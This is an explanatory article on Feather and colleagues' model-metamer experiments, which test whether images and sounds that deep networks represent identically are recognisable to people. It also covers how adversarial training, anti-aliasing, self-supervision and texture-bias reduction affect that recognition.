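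The class check uses the network's output. The experiments with people use 16 everyday categories, such as bird, chair and knife, but most of the networks choose among 1,000 narrower labels, 231 of which belong to one of the 16 categories. Feather and colleagues took whichever of the 231 the network rated most probable, and the metamer passed if that label was in the same category as the label for the photograph. A metamer of one breed of dog could pass with the label of another breed. For models with no classifier, they trained one on top. Very few images passed the comparison with random pairs but failed the class check, so Feather and colleagues suggest that later studies could drop the class check.

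### What the checks let through

Matching more closely than random pairs is a much weaker requirement than having equal representations. If the closest of the million pairs had a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, a candidate with 6 decibels would pass on that measure, although its normalised error would be 0.5. Most metamers in the study far exceeded the requirement, with correlations close to 1. If a paper reports only that its metamers passed such a test, readers can't tell how close the matches were.

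Small errors can also grow through the network. In the earlier example, the photograph's activations were (2, 1) and the candidate's were (1.9, 1.1). If a unit at the next stage computes ReLU(u₁ − u₂ − 0.9), it gives 0.1 for the photograph and 0 for the candidate. An error of about 6 per cent at the matched stage becomes 100 per cent one stage later. The class check would catch this only if the error changed the predicted category.

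Feather and colleagues looked for such growth directly by measuring the match again at the final stage of their vision networks, using metamers from 219 stages. The average Spearman correlation there exceeded 0.99 for metamers from 209 of those stages, and for metamers from all 127 stages of their hearing networks. Errors therefore rarely disturbed the order of the final activations, though a rank correlation would not detect changes in their size that preserved the order.

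### When the search gets stuck

Gradient descent stops making progress when no small change to the image reduces the mismatch. In a deep network, the mismatch is a non-convex function of the pixels, so the search can stop at a local minimum where the mismatch is still well above zero.

A search can stop short of a match even when the input is a single number. Suppose a stage turns the number x into x³ − 3x, and the target activation is 5, which an input of about 2.28 produces. A search that starts from x = −2 begins with an activation of −2 and raises x until it reaches −1, where the activation is 2. A small move in either direction would lower the activation, so the search stays there with an error of 3. A search from x = 1.5 would have found the match.

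This kind of failure does not produce false metamers, because the criteria apply to the finished image regardless of how the search found it, but it does leave some stages untested. Feather and colleagues could not make metamers from the classifier of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so they tested only the earlier stages that process the image. The ordinary search also failed at some stages of HMAX. For those stages, they first matched a random subset of the units, switching to a new subset every 50 steps, and later matched all of them. This helped the search, but the finished images still had to meet the same criteria.

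When a metamer did not meet the criteria, participants saw the original photograph instead, and the researchers counted the answer with those for unaltered photographs. Each stage's score therefore comes only from photographs that the search could match. If those photographs were easier or harder to recognise than the rest, the score would shift, so it helps to know how many searches failed at each stage.

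A more serious worry is that late-stage metamers look like noise because the search stopped before removing all the noise it started from. In that case, stages with poorer matches should have less recognisable metamers. Across all their stages, Feather and colleagues found that the quality of the match either did not predict human recognition or explained only a very small part of it. This is good evidence that incomplete searches did not produce the main result. It doesn't show what a perfectly matched image would look like, because the comparison covers only images whose match had already passed as good enough.

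They also tested two versions of the search in a laboratory experiment with ten people and one network, ResNet50. One version limited the length of each step, much like the main procedure. The other used Adam, a common method that adapts its steps to recent gradients. The two sets of metamers looked different, but people recognised them about equally well, and those from late stages were unrecognisable in both sets. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* also reports that metamers from the late layers of single networks remain unrecognisable.

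### Which metamers the search finds

A search can match the activations very well and still return an unrepresentative member of the metamer set. In the toy eye, the metamers of (2, 2, 2, 2) are the lights (2 + t, 2 − t, 2 + t, 2 − t), with t from −2 to 2, and the starting light fixes t. Suppose each search starts from noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in every band, the same proportion of noise that Feather and colleagues use for images. Then t in the finished metamer has a standard deviation of only 0.1. About 95 per cent of the metamers will have t between −0.2 and 0.2, which is the middle tenth of the set, even if they all pass a test of their activations.

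Deep networks offer no such simple formula, but the same concern applies. Feather and colleagues show metamers made from four different samples of white noise, for both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. These examples help rule out the possibility that one unlucky sample produced the result, but they cannot reveal a bias that all white noise shares. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that gradient-based metamers lie much closer to their reference images than the images found by its own gradient-free search. This is some evidence that the gradient-based pixel search covers a limited region.

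How much uneven sampling matters depends on the claim. It does not affect Feather and colleagues' conclusion that a network has invariances that people lack, because a single well-matched metamer that people cannot recognise is enough to show this, even if that metamer is rare.

Ranking networks by how often people recognise their metamers requires more evidence, because the search may not sample each network's metamers evenly. Suppose people could recognise exactly half of each of two networks' metamers. If the search found recognisable metamers 80 per cent of the time for one network and 20 per cent of the time for the other, the first would look four times as human-like, even though the two full sets were equally recognisable. The experiment with Adam cannot rule this out because it used only one network. A stronger test would vary the starting images and the search method for several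 networks and check whether their ranking stayed the same.

The threshold for passing also makes networks harder to rank. Each network's metamers have to match more closely than random pairs of images do in that network, so metamers from two networks can both pass even if one set matches less closely. Researchers who compare networks need to report the actual matching errors alongside the recognition scores.

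### Judging a published metamer

A reader can use these checks on a metamer in a published paper:

- The researchers measured the match on the finished image, in the unmodified network.
- They report the normalised error or signal-to-noise ratio as well as any correlation.
- They show how unrelated images score at the same stage of the same network.
- They checked later stages too, or at least the network's final label.
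- They state how many searches failed and how they treated those cases.
- They describe the starting image and any penalties on unnatural images.
- If they rank networks, they show that the order survives a change in the search.

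## Showing metamers to people

Once a metamer has passed the checks on its activations, the network's response to it is known, but finding out how people respond requires an experiment. Colour scientists ask people whether two lights look the same, whereas Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in a single image.

### Why people name the object

Feather and colleagues considered a same-different test too sensitive for their purpose. A person comparing two images can use any difference that any part of the visual system registers, even one that doesn't matter for recognising the object. A network trained only to name objects need not keep all that detail, so it could fail the test even if it discarded exactly the information that people ignore when they name things.

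Suppose that shape and colour describe an image completely, and that people see both but name objects by shape alone. The reference image shows a red car.

| What the network keeps | A possible metamer of the red car | Looks the same to people? | Gets the same name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Red car | Yes | Yes |
| Shape only | Blue car | No | Yes |
| Colour only | Red bottle | No | No |

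The network that keeps only shape and the network that keeps only colour would both fail a same-different test, but only the first would pass a recognition test, because it has the invariance that people use for naming. The recognition test is also more lenient, since any network that fails it would fail a same-different test as well. If people cannot tell that a metamer shows a car, they can certainly tell it apart from the photograph of the car.

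The rule behind the recognition test can be written exactly. Let c(x) be the category that people give to an image x, and let f(x) be the network's activations at the chosen stage. The network passes at that stage if

f(x′) = f(x) implies c(x′) = c(x)

for every reference x and every image x′. In other words, the activations must contain enough information to work out what people would answer. If the network's invariances are all human ones, people should name every metamer correctly, including those from the last stage.

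Passing the test reveals little by itself, because a stage can pass without recognising anything. A stage that copied the pixels would pass, since only the photograph itself would produce the same activations as the photograph. The early stages of most networks pass for a similar reason, because their metamers closely resemble the photographs. It would be more impressive if people still recognised a late-stage metamer that looked quite different from its photograph. Feather and colleagues suggest combining the recognition test with a same-different test to distinguish these two ways of passing.

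### The first version, in 2019

Jenelle Feather, Alex Durango, Ray Gonzalez and Josh McDermott of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first ran such a test for *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. Using metamers of natural images and sounds, they found differences between the networks' representations and human ones. When the team presented the result at NeurIPS, MIT News (2019) reported that networks and people learn different invariances.

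The experiments took place in a laboratory and used the same two tasks as the later study. People named the object in 88.8 per cent of unaltered images and the word in 86.3 per cent of unaltered speech clips. The researchers used these scores as a standard for judging whether people tested online were doing the task properly. The later study tested many more networks, including several kinds that learn without labels.

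### The 2023 experiment

Feather and colleagues took 400 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks do not train on this set. The photographs were split evenly among 16 categories, which range from animals and vehicles to household objects such as ovens and clocks. They made a metamer of each photograph at every stage they wanted to test.

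Each trial showed a cross in the centre of the screen, then an image, then a patch of noise, each for 300 milliseconds. The noise, called a mask, interrupts the visual system's processing of the image. A grid of 16 icons then appeared, one for each category, and the participant clicked on one. Someone guessing at random would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

Participants saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage of one network, so that recognising a bear in an easy version could not help them identify it in a harder one. The computer randomly assigned the 400 photographs to the conditions in roughly equal numbers and showed the conditions in mixed order.

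In the experiment on standard networks, each participant saw only about 11 images from each stage, because the images covered 36 stages as well as the original photographs. With 22 participants, the score for a stage is based on roughly 240 answers. If everyone were guessing, that score would usually fall within about three percentage points of 6.25%, so the experiment can distinguish guessing from even modest recognition.

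The researchers recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nobody supervised the participants, so the researchers screened them. After 16 practice trials with feedback, participants completed 12 trials that mixed photographs and metamers, and had to get at least 7 right. That was the lowest score among 16 people who had seen the same images in the laboratory. The main experiment also contained 16 catch trials, each showing one of the response icons. The analysis included only people who got at least 15 of these right.

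Of the 417 people who started, 341 continued to the main experiments and 270 met all the requirements. The researchers divided these 270 people among 12 experiments, with about 20 in each. They chose that number because a pilot with ten people suggested that 18 participants would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest difference they expected to analyse.

Because the screening trials included metamers, the screening may have removed some people who were attentive but bad at recognising distorted images. Removing them would raise the scores for metamers, so it cannot explain why those scores were low. The short exposure alone cannot explain the low scores either, because the original photographs also appeared for only 300 milliseconds and people named them about as accurately as in the laboratory, or more so. The experiment does not show whether people would have recognised more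 of the intermediate metamers if they had seen them for longer.

Having to choose one of 16 categories also makes the test easier. Five of the categories are animals, so a person who can make out only that an image contains an animal, and guesses among those five, will be right 20 per cent of the time, more than three times the chance rate of 6.25 per cent. Feather and colleagues note that people can score above chance even on severely distorted images. A score somewhat above chance therefore doesn't mean that people saw the object clearly.

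### Standard networks

The first experiment tested five networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. AlexNet and VGG-19 are chains of convolutional layers that end in several layers without a map of positions. ResNet50 and ResNet101 are much deeper and have shortcuts around their layers. CORnet-S has four main stages named after areas of the visual cortex (V1, V2, V4 and IT).

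The five networks were serious candidates for models of human vision. At the time of the experiment, they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score, a benchmark that measures how well a network's activations predict the responses of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys.

In all five networks, people recognized metamers from late stages less accurately than those from early stages. Metamers from the first stages generally looked like the photographs, and people could name them. Many from the last stages looked like noise, and Feather and colleagues describe accuracy there as "near-chance". They plot accuracy at every stage for each network but don't give exact figures for the latest stages in the text.

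The networks classified their own metamers about as accurately as the original photographs, as expected, because the search had matched their activations. The researchers compared human and network accuracy on the same images and found a significant difference for every network (p < 0.0001). The size of the difference also varied significantly between stages. Since the networks' accuracy is high by construction, these tests mainly confirm that people's accuracy fell. The size of that drop matters more, and for metamers from the last stages, people's accuracy fell almost as far as it could.

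People who score near chance may still see something in the images. If everyone called the cat metamers dogs and the dog metamers cats, their score for both categories would be zero, but their answers would still depend on the category of the original photograph. To look for such patterns in the AlexNet and ResNet50 metamers, the researchers combined the data from every experiment that included either network and counted how often people gave each of the 16 answers to metamers from each category. They then randomly split the participants in half 1,000 times and checked whether the two halves made the same mistakes.

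At the late stages, the halves agreed no more than expected by chance. This rules out consistent confusion between categories and supports the simpler explanation that people were guessing. In *Study*, a McGovern Institute news article about the research, Feather says the metamers have no interpretable features that a person could use to classify the object or word.

At stages where people recognised some metamers, they tended to agree on which ones. The researchers tested this with a version of AlexNet trained on images with random noise added. They used the responses of half of the 40 participants to select the 50 most recognisable and 50 least recognisable metamers from the network's third ReLU stage. The other half also recognised the first set more often than the second. The same procedure found no reliable difference for the network's final stage. An average score of, say, 50 per cent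 at an intermediate stage can therefore come from a mix of metamers that nearly everyone recognises and others that almost nobody does.

Feather and colleagues looked at examples themselves before running each experiment. They could see the largest effects that way, but natural images vary so much that they could not reliably predict the outcome. They suggest this is one reason earlier visualisation studies had not drawn attention to the problem, since most came from computer science, where experiments with human observers are not the norm.

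### Networks trained on more images

One possible explanation is that the networks were trained on too few photographs. A network trained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains might have to represent objects in a more human way. A second experiment, with 21 participants, tested five networks trained on larger collections.

| Networks | Training data |
|---|---|
| CLIP, in a ResNet50 version and a vision transformer version | 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet |
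| ResNet50 and ResNeXt101, with semi-weakly supervised learning | 940 million public images with hashtags, then ImageNet |
| A large vision transformer | About 14 million images in some 21,000 categories, then ImageNet |

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional layer processes only a small neighbourhood at a time. So the experiment varied the architecture as well as the amount of data.

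For all five, people's recognition of the metamers fell with depth and approached chance at the latest stages. The ResNet50 networks allow the most direct comparison, because the same basic architecture was trained both on ImageNet alone and with the 940 million additional images, roughly 730 times as many as ImageNet contains. The extra data did not make the late-stage metamers recognisable.

Larger training sets do reduce a different weakness, which is that networks trained only on photographs are often worse than people at recognising unusual images such as line drawings and silhouettes. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision networks on two benchmarks of this ability. One measures accuracy on photographs altered by noise, blur, fog and similar distortions. The other measures whether a network succeeds and fails on the same sketches, silhouettes and similar images as people do.

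Neither score predicted how well people recognised metamers from the network's final stage (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17, neither statistically significant). A network can therefore become better at recognising unusual images without losing the invariances that make its metamers unrecognisable.

### Networks trained without labels

Training with labels was another possible cause. A network that learns only to choose among 1,000 labels doesn't need to keep information that has no effect on the choice. Animals and children learn to see with far fewer labels, so their visual systems might keep more.

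Self-supervised networks learn from images alone. Training makes several altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it, flipping it, changing its colours or blurring it, and adjusts the network to represent the copies similarly. Some versions also push the representations of different photographs apart. The researchers tested three such networks with the ResNet50 architecture (SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL) and one based on AlexNet (IPCL). For comparison, they also tested networks with the same architectures trained on labelled images. The ResNet50 experiment had 21 participants and the AlexNet experiment had 23.

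Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages. But recognition still declined with depth and approached chance by the final stage, and metamers from late stages looked little like the photographs. Training with labels may affect the stage at which metamers become hard to recognise, but these networks had unrecognisable metamers without it.

Feather and colleagues find this particularly striking because self-supervised training is designed to produce invariance. The training rewards a network for ignoring crops and colour changes, which people also ignore when they name an object. But it compares photographs only with altered copies of themselves and with other photographs, so the network is never penalised for representing a patch of noise the way it represents a bear. A network can therefore learn all the intended invariances and also acquire many others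 that the training never tests.

### Networks trained to rely less on texture

Networks also tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. If a network represented a cat mostly by the texture of its fur, its metamers might have that texture but lack the outline people need to recognize a cat. Such a network would be responding to a real feature of the photograph, and training it to use shape might make its metamers recognizable to people.

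Stylized ImageNet is a dataset designed to reduce this bias. A program repaints each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, keeping the content but replacing the texture. Texture no longer indicates the right answer, so a network has to rely more on shape. Feather and colleagues showed 21 participants metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained on these images.

Metamers from networks trained to reduce texture bias were about as hard for people to recognise as those from the ordinary versions of the same networks. The difference between the two kinds of training did not vary detectably across stages for either ResNet50 (p = 0.979) or AlexNet (p = 0.487). A small benefit could have gone undetected, but texture bias cannot be the main reason the metamers are hard to recognise if reducing it makes so little difference.

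### An older model and the speech networks

Feather and colleagues also tested HMAX, a hand-designed model with only four stages, with 20 participants and black-and-white versions of 200 of the photographs. People found metamers from its last stage about as hard to recognise as those of the deep networks. A model can therefore have invariances that people lack without being very deep or learning its features by gradient descent.

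The result also held for sound. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained to recognise the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Both take as input a cochleagram, which represents how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, much as the inner ear does. One network uses the ResNet50 architecture and the other a simpler convolutional design with nine stages. Twenty participants, all of whom had passed a headphone check, listened to clips of speech and their metamers and typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 possibilities, so guessing would be right about 0.13 per cent of the time. Metamers from the late stages of both networks sounded like noise, and participants recognised markedly fewer words in them, although the networks still recognised the words. The visual result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of photographs or of the 16-category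 task.

### What the results leave open

Labels, texture bias and a shortage of training images are not sufficient explanations for people's difficulty recognising the metamers, at least in the forms that Feather and colleagues tested. They changed only one or two factors at a time, so a combination of changes might still do better. The researchers suspect the cause is something that supervised and self-supervised networks have in common. Some metamers became easier to recognise when the networks were trained on adversarial examples or modified to reduce aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network discards samples too coarsely.

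Data collection ended in December 2022, and vision networks have changed since then. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeated the recognition test with people on newer vision models. The closest follow-up is *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, which again found late-layer metamers of single networks unrecognisable. *MAME* uses human feedback to explore metamers, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* applies the method to networks that process graphs, but neither repeats the 2023 experiment. The human evidence therefore covers a broad range of networks up to 2022, and nearly all of that evidence comes from one research group. Feather and colleagues have published their metamers, trained networks, human data and experiment code, so another laboratory could run the same test on a current model.

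## Changing the network so that people recognise its metamers

Adversarial training and a redesign to reduce aliasing both helped people recognise metamers, but neither made those from late stages as recognisable as photographs.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training creates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Each time a photograph comes up, the computer does three things:

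1. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error on the correct label.
2. It moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error and repeats this several times, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered image, which keeps the photograph's original label.

The adversarial search, like the metamer search, uses derivatives to adjust pixels. The metamer search can produce any image whose activations match, whereas the adversarial search must stay close to the photograph and is meant to change the network's answer.

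For one version of AlexNet, Feather and colleagues limited the length of the change to 3 and took seven steps of 1.5 each. A change of length 3, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 0.008, or two of 256 brightness levels. For other networks, they limited the change to each value separately, to four or eight levels.

### Why it need not help

A network is robust if it correctly labels every image that people cannot tell apart from the reference. It passes the metamer test if people correctly label every image that it represents identically to the reference. Feather and colleagues point out that a network can meet either condition without meeting the other. Adversarial training gives a network more of the invariances that people have, but it does not necessarily remove the invariances that people lack.

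Suppose two numbers describe an image, s for its shape and t for its fine texture. People use only s to name the object, calling it a bird if s is positive and a boat if s is negative. They do not notice changes in t of up to 0.3. In photographs, t is always a tenth of s. A standard network computes s + 10t and outputs "bird" if the result is positive. It classifies every photograph correctly but relies heavily on texture.

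The reference is a photograph of a bird, with (s, t) = (1, 0.1). Lowering t by 0.3 gives (1, −0.2), which people still see as the same bird but the network classifies as a boat. Suppose adversarial training corrects this by reducing the weight on t, so that the network computes s + t.

| Image (s, t) | What people call it | Standard network, s + 10t | After adversarial training, s + t |
|---|---|---|---|
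| (1, 0.1), the reference | Bird | 2 | 1.1 |
| (1, −0.2), the adversarial example | Bird | −1 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0.3) | Boat | 2 | −0.7 |
| (−1, 2.1) | Boat | 20 | 1.1 |

After training, the network classifies the adversarial example correctly, and (−1, 0.3) is no longer a metamer of the bird. But (−1, 2.1) has become one, and people call it a boat. The network is now robust to small changes in texture, yet it still fails the metamer test because a large enough change in texture can cancel a change in shape.

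The training could also have solved the problem. If no image could have a t above 1, every metamer of the bird would now have an s of at least 0.1, and people would recognise them all. Only an experiment can show which outcome is closer to what happens in a real network.

### What it did to recognition

Feather and colleagues tested three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet, with 20 participants for each architecture. They used the same 16-category recognition test as before. People recognised significantly more metamers from each of the five than from the standard network (p < 0.0001).

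The researchers also trained control networks on photographs with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. People recognised significantly fewer metamers from each control than from its adversarially trained counterpart. Training on random changes is usually a poor defence against adversarial examples as well. With 150,528 pixel values, a random change of length 3 typically moves the image only about 0.008 in the direction that most increases the error, while an adversarial change can put almost its full length into that direction.

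The networks with more recognisable metamers were also worse at classifying ordinary photographs, as the supplement to the study reports. These are their accuracies when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels:

| Changes added during training | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial, total length up to 3 | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels per value | 47.9% | 29.7% |
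| Random, total length 3 | 76.6% | 58.0% |
| Random, 8 levels per value | 73.1% | 57.7% |

So better classification by the network does not explain why people recognised the metamers better. Choosing networks by their accuracy on photographs would have ruled out all the adversarially trained ones.

In a further experiment with AlexNet, adversarial training made metamers from the final stage about as recognisable as metamers from the third ReLU stage, five stages earlier, of a version trained with random changes. People agreed on which of the final-stage metamers they could recognise. For some photographs, at least eight people saw the metamer and all of them named it correctly, while for others everyone who saw it was wrong.

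Late-stage metamers were not fully recognisable in any version. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* likewise reports that, in the 2023 results, adversarial training improved recognition the most but did not make the metamers fully recognisable. A later search that used an image generator gave a conflicting result for the deep layers of robust networks.

### Where to add the changes

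Feather and colleagues used the speech networks to test whether it matters where the adversarial changes enter the network. Training does not alter the calculation that turns a recording into a cochleagram, so the researchers could make the adversarial changes to either the sound wave or the cochleagram.

Adversarial training with changes to the sound wave made metamers more recognisable in four of five networks. The exception was a ResNet50 trained with the larger of two limits on the length of the change (p = 0.59), although the smaller limit had helped the same architecture. Stronger adversarial training therefore does not always make metamers more recognisable.

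For both architectures, people recognised more words in the metamers of networks trained with changes to the cochleagram than in those of networks trained with changes to the sound wave. Random changes to the cochleagram again did not help as much. Feather and colleagues suggest that changing an intermediate representation may sometimes be more effective than changing the input. But the size limits on changes to the cochleagram and to the sound wave are not directly comparable, so part of the difference could come from how strong the changes were.

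### Changing the search instead of the network

Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like noise than those from standard networks. If this is only because the training makes the images smoother, a search that favours smooth images should make a standard network's metamers just as recognisable. Feather and colleagues tested this with the penalised metamers of standard AlexNet described earlier.

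Twenty participants saw metamers made with the penalties, along with metamers made without them from standard AlexNet and an adversarially trained version. The penalties made metamers somewhat easier to recognise with either step size, but people recognised the adversarially trained network's metamers significantly better than the penalised ones.

Adversarial training changes the network's weights, which can change which images are metamers, whereas a penalty only changes which metamer the search returns. In the toy example, adversarial training removed (−1, 0.3), which people call a boat, from the bird's metamer set.

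### Aliasing

Networks shrink an image as they process it, often by keeping only every second or fourth value in a row. This can turn a fine pattern into a different one, an error called aliasing. For example, a network might keep only the first, third, fifth and seventh pixels in each row of eight, where 1 is white and 0 is black.

| Row of pixels | Every second value | Every second value after blurring |
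|---|---|---|
| Stripes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Stripes moved by one pixel (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Plain white | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Plain grey | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

Without blurring, the stripes become identical to plain white, or to plain black if they are moved by one pixel. By the sampling theorem, recording a repeating pattern correctly takes more than two samples per repetition. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so the shrunken row has only one sample per repetition.

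The remedy is to remove overly fine patterns before discarding any values. The last column shows the result of first replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, treating the row as a loop. This simple low-pass filter keeps coarse variation and removes fine variation. The stripes now give the same result wherever they start, and the network can distinguish them from plain white.

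Both methods discard information by reducing eight numbers to four. Without the filter, stripes are a metamer of white, but with it they are a metamer of grey. People also see grey when they look at fine stripes from far enough away, so the filter replaces an invariance people lack with one they have.

Feather and colleagues built a version of AlexNet called LowpassAlexNet on this principle. In the standard network, the first layer applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. LowpassAlexNet applies them at every pixel, blurs the result and then keeps every fourth value. The standard network's pooling steps take the largest value in each small neighbourhood, moving two positions at a time. LowpassAlexNet replaces these steps with weighted averages whose weights fall off smoothly from the centre. The two networks have the same number of activations at every stage the researchers tested,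 so the number of activations cannot explain any difference between their metamers.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

The researchers compared LowpassAlexNet with VOneAlexNet, whose first block imitates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. This block contains fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and orientations, and it adds random noise to their responses during training. Earlier work had shown that such a block makes networks more robust to adversarial examples.

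To make the comparison fair, the researchers used a copy of LowpassAlexNet from partway through training, when its accuracy on photographs was 47.6 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for VOneAlexNet. They also drew one sample of noise for VOneAlexNet and kept it for all the tests, so that the network always gave the same response to the same image.

LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were about equally robust to small adversarial changes on all three measures of the size of the change, and both were more robust than standard AlexNet. However, twenty participants recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's (p < 0.0001). Reducing aliasing helped a lot at intermediate stages but only a little at the final ones.

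VOneAlexNet even did better on two other tests of robustness. In one, the computer makes small changes to a noise image until the network puts it in a chosen category. In the other, it slightly alters one photograph until its activations at some stage approach those of another, as in the earlier example of the dog given a chair's activations. A network can resist these small changes and still have unrecognisable metamers that differ more from the photograph.

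VOneAlexNet has more activations than LowpassAlexNet at every convolutional stage (about 1.6 million versus 193,600 at the first). People still found VOneAlexNet's metamers harder to recognise than LowpassAlexNet's, so the information a stage keeps matters more here than its number of activations.

This pair of networks shows that a robustness score alone cannot predict whether people will recognise a network's metamers, though a single pair cannot show how robustness and recognisability are usually related. Reducing aliasing makes the middle stages of AlexNet more human-like, but something else must cause most of the mismatch at the end of the network.

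### Two groups can produce a correlation

Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise final-stage metamers more often when the network was more robust (correlation 0.73, p < 0.001). They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples relative to accuracy on ordinary images. Taken alone, this correlation suggests that making a network more robust makes its metamers more recognisable, which seems to contradict the comparison of the two AlexNets.

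But the 26 networks form two groups, and the difference between the groups produces most of the correlation. The same thing happens with these eight invented networks:

| Training | Robustness | Metamers that people recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1% | 8% |
| Standard | 2% | 12% |
| Standard | 3% | 6% |
| Standard | 4% | 10% |
| Adversarial | 40% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 45% | 70% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 40% |
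| Adversarial | 55% | 60% |

The rank correlation is exactly 0 among the four standard networks and also among the four adversarially trained ones. It is 0.76 across all eight because every adversarially trained network ranks above every standard one on both measures. A network's robustness therefore predicts which group it belongs to, but not how it ranks within that group on the other measure.

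To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested 25 adversarially trained networks. Eight came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and the rest came from the same collections as those eight. They included convolutional networks and vision transformers, trained with several limits on the size of the adversarial change. Both robustness and metamer recognition varied considerably, but the correlation between them fell to 0.31 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

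Robustness could still be moderately related to how recognisable a network's metamers are, because with only 25 networks, a rough calculation puts the true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself is not the cause. The two AlexNets support that conclusion more directly than the weak correlation does. The speech networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.63 across 17 networks and no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained ones.

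### Unusual images and brain recordings

As the previous section described, a network's performance on unusual images did not predict how well people recognised its metamers. Feather and colleagues also checked whether its Brain-Score predicted this.

Most of Brain-Score's tests fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, then check how well it predicts new data. For each of four visual areas, the researchers took the stage of each network that best matched the area and measured how well people recognised metamers from that stage.

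| Visual area | Correlation with metamer recognition | p after correction |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| V2 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| V4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| IT | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the correction multiplies each p-value by four. Without it, the p-value for IT, the latest of these areas, would have been about 0.02. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest relationship in V4 and IT, though one far from perfect. The researchers estimate that, given the noise in both measurements, the correlation for IT could have reached 0.92.

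The toy example shows how a network can predict brain responses well and still have strange metamers. Suppose a cell's response equals s. In photographs, t is always a tenth of s, so the standard network's output, s + 10t, equals 2s, and halving it predicts the cell's response perfectly. After adversarial training, the output s + t equals 1.1s, and dividing it by 1.1 works just as well. The two networks would therefore get the same score on photographs, although they have different metamers. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs images that break the fixed ratio between shape and texture, which a metamer search can produce.

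The result for hearing was similar. The researchers used the speech networks to predict brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 everyday sounds. Across the whole auditory cortex, the correlation between how accurately a network predicted the scans and how well people recognised its metamers was −0.06. In the region most responsive to speech, the correlation was 0.58, but this was not significant after correction (p = 0.08).

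### Using metamers to improve networks

Feather and colleagues propose using metamers, alongside existing benchmarks, to guide the design of new models of the brain. Papers from 2025 use metamers mainly to evaluate networks or to explore what those networks ignore. *MAME* describes the overlap between a network's metamers and human ones as a measure of how well the two align. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* switches from one network to another every few steps while searching for a metamer. With suitable settings, groups of convolutional networks can then produce recognisable metamers even from late layers, but the method doesn't change the networks themselves.

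A more basic change would be for late stages to discard less information. Feather and colleagues suggest that biological systems may keep an object's identity and pose as separate directions in one representation, rather than mapping different views of the object onto the same representation. A later step could then read off the identity and ignore the pose. In the toy example, a stage that passed on both s and t would have no metamers except the reference itself, and a classifier that read only s would still ignore texture. Training a network on several tasks might encourage it to keep more information, because information that is useless for naming an object may be needed for another task.

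They also think that generative models would probably have more recognisable metamers. A standard classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given image, whereas a generative model estimates how probable an image is for a given label. A generative model should therefore treat a patch of noise differently from a photograph of a bear, since noise is a very improbable picture of a bear. Training with generative objectives had improved models' agreement with people on small tasks, but when the study appeared in 2023, researchers had no way to build a generative model that recognised objects as well as people do.

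## Showing metamers to other networks

A second network can replace the people in a recognition test. If the second network puts the first network's metamer in the same category as the reference photograph, the metamer has kept whatever the second network uses to classify the object. If it chooses a different category, the first network is insensitive to a change that alters the second network's classification.

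### The transfer test

Feather and colleagues ran this test on the networks from their experiments with people. They took the metamers from one stage of one network, passed them through every other network trained for the same sense, and recorded how often each observer network chose the right category. They averaged the observers' accuracy into one score for the stage, then repeated this with each network as the source of the metamers. They left the source network out of the average because the search had already ensured that it classified its metamers correctly.

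Each visual network's metamers were tested on 28 or 29 other networks, and each hearing network's on 16 or 17. Guessing would be right 1 time in 16 for images and 1 time in 794 for speech.

The observer networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of the standard ResNet50, and results were similar for the self-supervised versions. They recognised metamers from the adversarially trained versions significantly more often than those from the standard or self-supervised versions (p < 0.0001). Reducing aliasing also helped, but only at intermediate stages, where the observer networks recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers more often than those of standard AlexNet or VOneAlexNet.

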